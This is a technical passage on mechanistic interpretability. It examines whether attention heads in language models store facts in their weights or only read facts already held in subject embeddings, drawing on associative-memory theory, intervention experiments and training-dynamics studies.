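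Ahmad and colleagues mask the two circuits differently. They replace the input to a masked OV part with one from an altered prompt, but they drop a masked QK part entirely because mixing inputs from two prompts could produce misleading attention scores. The OV and QK masks are therefore different interventions, and comparing how many parts survive in each wouldn't show whether the pattern or the value matters more. The split also doesn't remove the shared input, since a QK part and an OV part can both read the basketball direction at "Jordan". It describes the weights in more detail, but separating the two effects still requires patching the pattern and the value separately.

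Another approach is to train models whose values are easier to read. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) passed each number in a head's value vector through a function that keeps it between zero and one, so that it could act as a detector for some feature. In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 per cent of these numbers became clear, selective detectors, and performance stayed close to that of a standard model. Each design was trained only once, at one size. The designs don't change how attention is calculated, so a basketball detector could show what the head reads from "Jordan", but the same signal could still affect how strongly the head attends to that name.

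## Deciding whether a head stores the fact or only reads it

A head whose values raise the logit of "basketball" for Jordan may store the fact that he plays it or only read it. The head stores the fact if its own weights map a vector that only identifies Jordan to "basketball". If an earlier layer has already written the sport into the residual stream at "Jordan" and the head copies it to the end of the prompt, the head is only reading the fact.

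Whether a head stores the fact or only reads it is a separate question from whether the value, pattern or joint account is right, because a head of either kind could attend to every athlete or only to basketball players. Split patches can't answer it because they replace finished value vectors, which don't show whether the sport came from the head's weights or from its input.

### Changing the sport and keeping the head

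To tell storing from reading, a researcher can change the stored representation of the fact, leave the head alone, and see whether it delivers the new fact:

1. Find the directions in the residual stream at the name that represent basketball and baseball.
2. Run the Jordan prompt. Just before the head's layer, remove the basketball signal at his name and add an equally strong baseball signal. Leave everything else there unchanged, including whatever identifies him as Jordan.
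3. Keep the head's weights and attention pattern as they were, and see which sport it writes.

If the head writes "baseball", it reads the sport. If it still writes "basketball", its weights may link basketball to Jordan's identity, or the researcher may have missed the direction the head reads. Swapping in the whole stream from Ruth's name wouldn't distinguish a head that stores the fact from one that reads it, because the swap changes both the identity and the sport, so either kind of head would write "baseball".

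For L16H20 in Pythia 2.8B, the evidence so far favours the view that it only reads the fact, since its fixed OV circuit extracts the sport reliably only after the early MLPs have looked it up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* also supports this view, but its experiments only deleted facts. It would be stronger evidence if a new sport were written in and the heads extracted it without being changed themselves.

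A head can also store one fact while reading another. If it turns a basketball direction into "NBA", it reads Jordan's sport, but its weights store the link between the sport and the league.

### Weights as an associative memory

A weight matrix can store facts as a sum of outer products, each of which turns one input vector into one output vector. For two athletes, with all vectors written as rows,

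$$W = e_{\text{Jordan}}^{\top}\, o_{\text{basketball}} + e_{\text{Ruth}}^{\top}\, o_{\text{baseball}}$$

Here $e$ identifies the athlete and $o$ is the output direction for the sport. Multiplying Jordan's vector by this matrix gives

$$e_{\text{Jordan}} W = (e_{\text{Jordan}} \cdot e_{\text{Jordan}})\, o_{\text{basketball}} + (e_{\text{Jordan}} \cdot e_{\text{Ruth}})\, o_{\text{baseball}}$$

If the two athletes' vectors are perpendicular, the second term is zero and only basketball comes out. If they overlap, the facts interfere. Take $e_{\text{Jordan}} = (1, 0)$ and $e_{\text{Ruth}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, with outputs $(1, 0)$ for basketball and $(0, 1)$ for baseball. Then

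$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_{\text{Jordan}} W = (1,\ 0.6), \qquad e_{\text{Ruth}} W = (0.6,\ 1)$$

The right sport still wins for both men, but by 0.4 instead of 1.

A reading head's matrix can have the same form, with directions for sports instead of athletes as its inputs. Such a head needs one term per sport, while a storing head needs one per athlete.

### How many facts the weights can hold

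Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) calculated the capacity of such memories in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. A $d \times d$ matrix can store only $d$ facts if the input vectors are perpendicular. With random vectors, which overlap only slightly in high dimensions, it can store $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors. The $d^2$ result assumes that every input has its own answer. If inputs share answers, the capacity of a linear map may fall to about $d$. This may limit how many athletes' sports an OV circuit can store, because the circuit is a linear map and thousands of athletes share a few answers.

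The researchers then designed a recall task for a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each prompt places one subject token and one relation token among noise tokens, and the model has to output the matching answer. No answer belongs to more than one relation. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations there are $SR$ facts, and they proved that either the attention layer or the MLP can store all of them.

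In the attention-only version, each head handles some of the subject and relation tokens and attends only to those. Its OV circuit turns a token into the sum of all the answers associated with it. "Jordan" might produce basketball, the United States and Chicago, and "sport" would produce all the sports. Only basketball appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. This resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues described in Pythia 2.8B, except that here the heads store the facts. Their attention and values both depend on the subject, so a storing head can look like an example of the joint account.

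In the MLP version, the heads copy the subject and relation vectors to the end of the prompt without storing any facts, and the MLP maps the sum of the two vectors to the answer.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the requirements are:

| | Attention stores the facts | MLP stores the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads × head size | At least $S + R$ | At least $S + R$ |
| Embedding size | At least $R$ and at least the number of answers per relation | No requirement beyond a logarithmic one |
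| MLP width × embedding size | No MLP needed | At least $SR$ |

The MLP must also be at least about as wide as the number of facts that share the most common answer. In both versions, the number of parameters that store the facts can grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. For the attention-only version, this holds when there are at least as many relations as answers per relation, but it needs more parameters when there are few relations and many answers. No design could do much better, because the number of bits needed to record the facts also grows in proportion to the number of facts.

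These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Nichani and colleagues also trained small models of many shapes and found that the number of facts they could learn with 99 per cent accuracy grew linearly with the total number of parameters. On one set of 1,024 facts, extra attention parameters could make up for a smaller MLP and vice versa, as long as attention had enough parameters to pick out the right tokens. This trade-off suggests that trained toy models can store facts in both parts, but accuracy alone doesn't show where a model stored a particular fact. The paper leaves open whether larger models store facts in this way.

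The proofs assume random, fixed embeddings, so Jordan's vector contains nothing about basketball and the fact has to be in the attention or MLP weights. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also uses fixed embeddings, but makes them exactly perpendicular, which simplifies the analysis and takes much more space. Its MLP has three hidden neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, so 1,500 athletes and three sports need 13,500 neurons.

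### A stored fact that attention hides

A head can store a fact and still fail to output it. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied a model with one layer, one head, no MLP and fixed perpendicular embeddings, whose value matrix stores every fact. They measured how strongly the matrix stores a fact as the score the subject's value vector gives the right answer, which is the push $g$ from earlier sections.

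They proved that such a model can answer every question correctly when it attends equally to the subject and the question, and that changing only the query and key weights can make some answers wrong. In their construction, a fact fails once attention to the subject falls to $c/g$ or below, where $g$ is the fact's push and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is 1, a fact with a push of 5 fails at 0.2 and one with a push of 2 fails at 0.5. A test of storage should therefore hold the attention pattern fixed, because otherwise a head may seem to have lost a fact that is still in its value matrix.

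The theory predicts that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts teaches a model to attend too little to subjects. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the better-known half of the facts gave 4 to 7 per cent higher accuracy on three sets of questions than fine-tuning on the other half. This result in pretrained models agrees with the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the models store facts in their value matrices.

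### Facts inside the subject's own vector

If a model can learn its embeddings, it can store the facts there, and the heads only have to read them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, published in May 2026, gives a construction in which each subject's embedding is a stack of blocks, one for each relation. Jordan's embedding would have one block that encodes basketball and another that encodes the United States. A small selector then picks out the block for the queried relation.

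The selector can be an MLP. In that version, attention just adds the subject and relation vectors, and the MLP subtracts a large number from every block except the right one. Its nonlinear function turns the negative results into zeros, so only the right block remains.

The selector can also be a set of attention heads, one for each relation, with no MLP. The sport head would work as follows:

1. Every subject has the same key, so the head can't tell Jordan from Ruth when it decides where to attend.
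2. The query depends only on the relation. If the question is about sport, the head attends to the subject. Otherwise it attends to the relation token itself.
3. The value matrix copies the sport block and drops the rest. The relation token has only zeros in that block, so it works as a resting position and the head writes nothing.

This head's attention pattern depends on the relation in the question, which is true of few heads in Pythia 2.8B. Among athletes, the head's behavior fits the value account.

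Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the sizes. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the head version needs $R$ heads of size $6 \log_2 N$ and an embedding of size

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 6 \log_2 R + 1$$

The MLP version has no need for the middle term. Two cases show how slowly the sizes grow:

| | 16 subjects, 4 relations | 4,096 subjects, 4 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 64 | 16,384 |
| Numbers in each block | 24 | 72 |
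| Embedding size with an MLP | 97 | 289 |
| Embedding size with heads only | 109 | 301 |

The logarithm has to be base 2 because it gives the number of bits needed to identify one of $N$ answers. Each block is six times that long so that the codes for different answers stay distinct. Natural logarithms would make the blocks about 30 per cent shorter, and the paper's proof that enough distinct codes exist would fail.

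With the small embedding size, the facts are stored in the embedding table instead of the attention and MLP weights, and the total number of parameters is similar. Each of the 4,096 subjects has its own vector of about 300 numbers, so the table holds over a million numbers.

The set-up also differs from the basketball case because, within each relation, every subject has a different answer. No two subjects share a sport, so there is no group of basketball players for a head to favour. The construction shows how a head could read one relation for all subjects, but it doesn't explain why a head would work for only some of them.

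### The freeze-and-swap experiment

To see whether training finds a similar solution, the researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. All models with an embedding size of at least 128 learned every fact. When they froze the subject embeddings at random values, a model needed an embedding size of at least 512 to learn 16 relations.

They then ran a version of the test for storing and reading:

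1. For each relation, fit a linear map that recovers the answer from the subject's embedding.
2. Freeze the trained model and invent a new random set of facts.
3. Use the linear maps to calculate new subject embeddings that encode the new facts.
4. Ask the model for the new facts without any further training.

The selector should give the new answers only if it reads facts rather than storing the old ones. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports substantial accuracy for the frozen model, but gives no exact figure in the text. This is good evidence that the selector had learned a general way to read facts.

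The selector in this experiment was an MLP. Attention was uniform, so the experiment didn't test the version with one head per relation. In the models with frozen random embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance. Fixed random embeddings can't contain facts, so these models had to store the facts they learned somewhere else. The near-chance accuracy alone doesn't prove that their weights stored the facts, because the embeddings contained no linear pattern to fit and the procedure produced more or less random vectors.

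In a narrower test, the researchers changed one answer in a subject's representation and checked whether the model gave the new answer to that question and its old answers to the others. The combined score was high in models with enough capacity, but it is somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best of several versions of each change.

The errors of models that were too small also help show where the facts are stored. In a model with learned embeddings and 59 per cent accuracy, 84 per cent of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving Jordan's country when asked for his sport. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39 per cent of the errors were of this kind, compared with 0.4 per cent expected by chance. Such errors are therefore more common when the embeddings hold the facts, but they also occur when the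 weights do.

### What tests on pretrained models add

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker and comes from the same researchers' linear probes of five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. For facts about people, the probes' average score rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. For facts from an independent collection based on Wikipedia, the right answer ranked first 53 to 55 per cent of the time in three models, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer.

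These results show that facts are available at the subject, but they don't show that a later head reads them. Even the score at the input embeddings is hard to interpret, because a name can suggest someone's gender, language or country without the model having stored anything about that person.

The result also affects what researchers can conclude from weights alone. Elhelo and Geva found heads that map the bare embedding of "France" to "Paris". The OV circuit may store the capital, or the embedding may already contain a direction for "Paris" that the head only reads. Replacing that direction with one for another capital, while leaving the rest of the embedding unchanged, would help distinguish the two.

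### Learning where to attend and learning the facts

Following a model through training can show whether its attention patterns and its knowledge of facts develop together. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, which gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The model first learned which answers were common, then stopped improving for a while, then learned facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

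To find out what changed during the plateau, the researchers swapped attention patterns between models:

1. Train a reference model and save copies of it along the way.
2. Start again from the same initial weights.
3. Throughout this second training run, replace the new model's attention patterns with those that one saved copy produces on the same text.

The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the plateau. Patterns from very early in training made it learn more slowly than patterns from the untrained model did, probably because the early model attended to the words that describe the question instead of to the name. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model goes through a similar stage, in which it answers from the relation alone, so it would name a sport for Jordan without using his name.

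The swap suggests that a model has to learn to attend to names before it can efficiently learn facts about the people. It doesn't show where the facts are stored, since the new model still learned its own value matrices and MLPs. The saved copy's attention patterns could also pass on some information about individuals, because a copy that had already learned facts about the people might attend slightly differently to each of them.

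A second result gives more direct evidence about storage. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns changed very little. A small MLP with no attention showed the same kind of forgetting on a simpler task. The researchers concluded that the damage was mainly in the MLPs. The stable patterns show that the heads still attended to much the same positions, but their value and output matrices could still have changed. Restoring the old MLP weights in one run and the old value and output matrices in another would show which brings the facts back.

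### Turnover among heads in a larger model

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the training of OLMo-7B, an openly released model with 1,024 attention heads. They compared 40 snapshots with the final model on ten relations, including the sports of 12 athletes. For each word, they traced back from the output and kept the heads and MLPs whose contribution passed a threshold.

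The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423, and the number active for the answer to a particular fact, but not for its relation as a whole, grew from 11 to 99. These fact-specific heads changed the most. From one snapshot to the next, only 48 per cent kept that role and 29 per cent became inactive, while 95 per cent of general-purpose heads kept theirs. Accuracy on a group of relations that included sports first reached 80 per cent at the fifth snapshot.

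Such turnover is easier to explain if heads read facts that other components store. If a single head stored a fact, the model should lose the fact when that head stopped contributing, unless another part of the model also stored it. But a head can also change category by moving slightly across the threshold, even if its function stays the same.

The MLPs looked steadier, as they would if they held the facts. But Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one unit and used a higher threshold, and they warn that both choices could make MLPs look more general than they are. Thousands of neurons could change roles inside a layer that stays active throughout. The study also measured only each head's whole contribution, so it can't show whether the head's attention pattern or its value vectors changed.

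The Pythia models also have public checkpoints from training, which would allow a more direct test. A researcher could take a head's value and output weights from a checkpoint that hadn't yet learned an athlete's sport and put them into the finished model, keeping the attention pattern fixed. If the head still wrote the right sport, the model couldn't have stored that fact in the head's value and output weights. If it didn't, the result would be unclear, because the direction that represents the sport may have shifted since the checkpoint.
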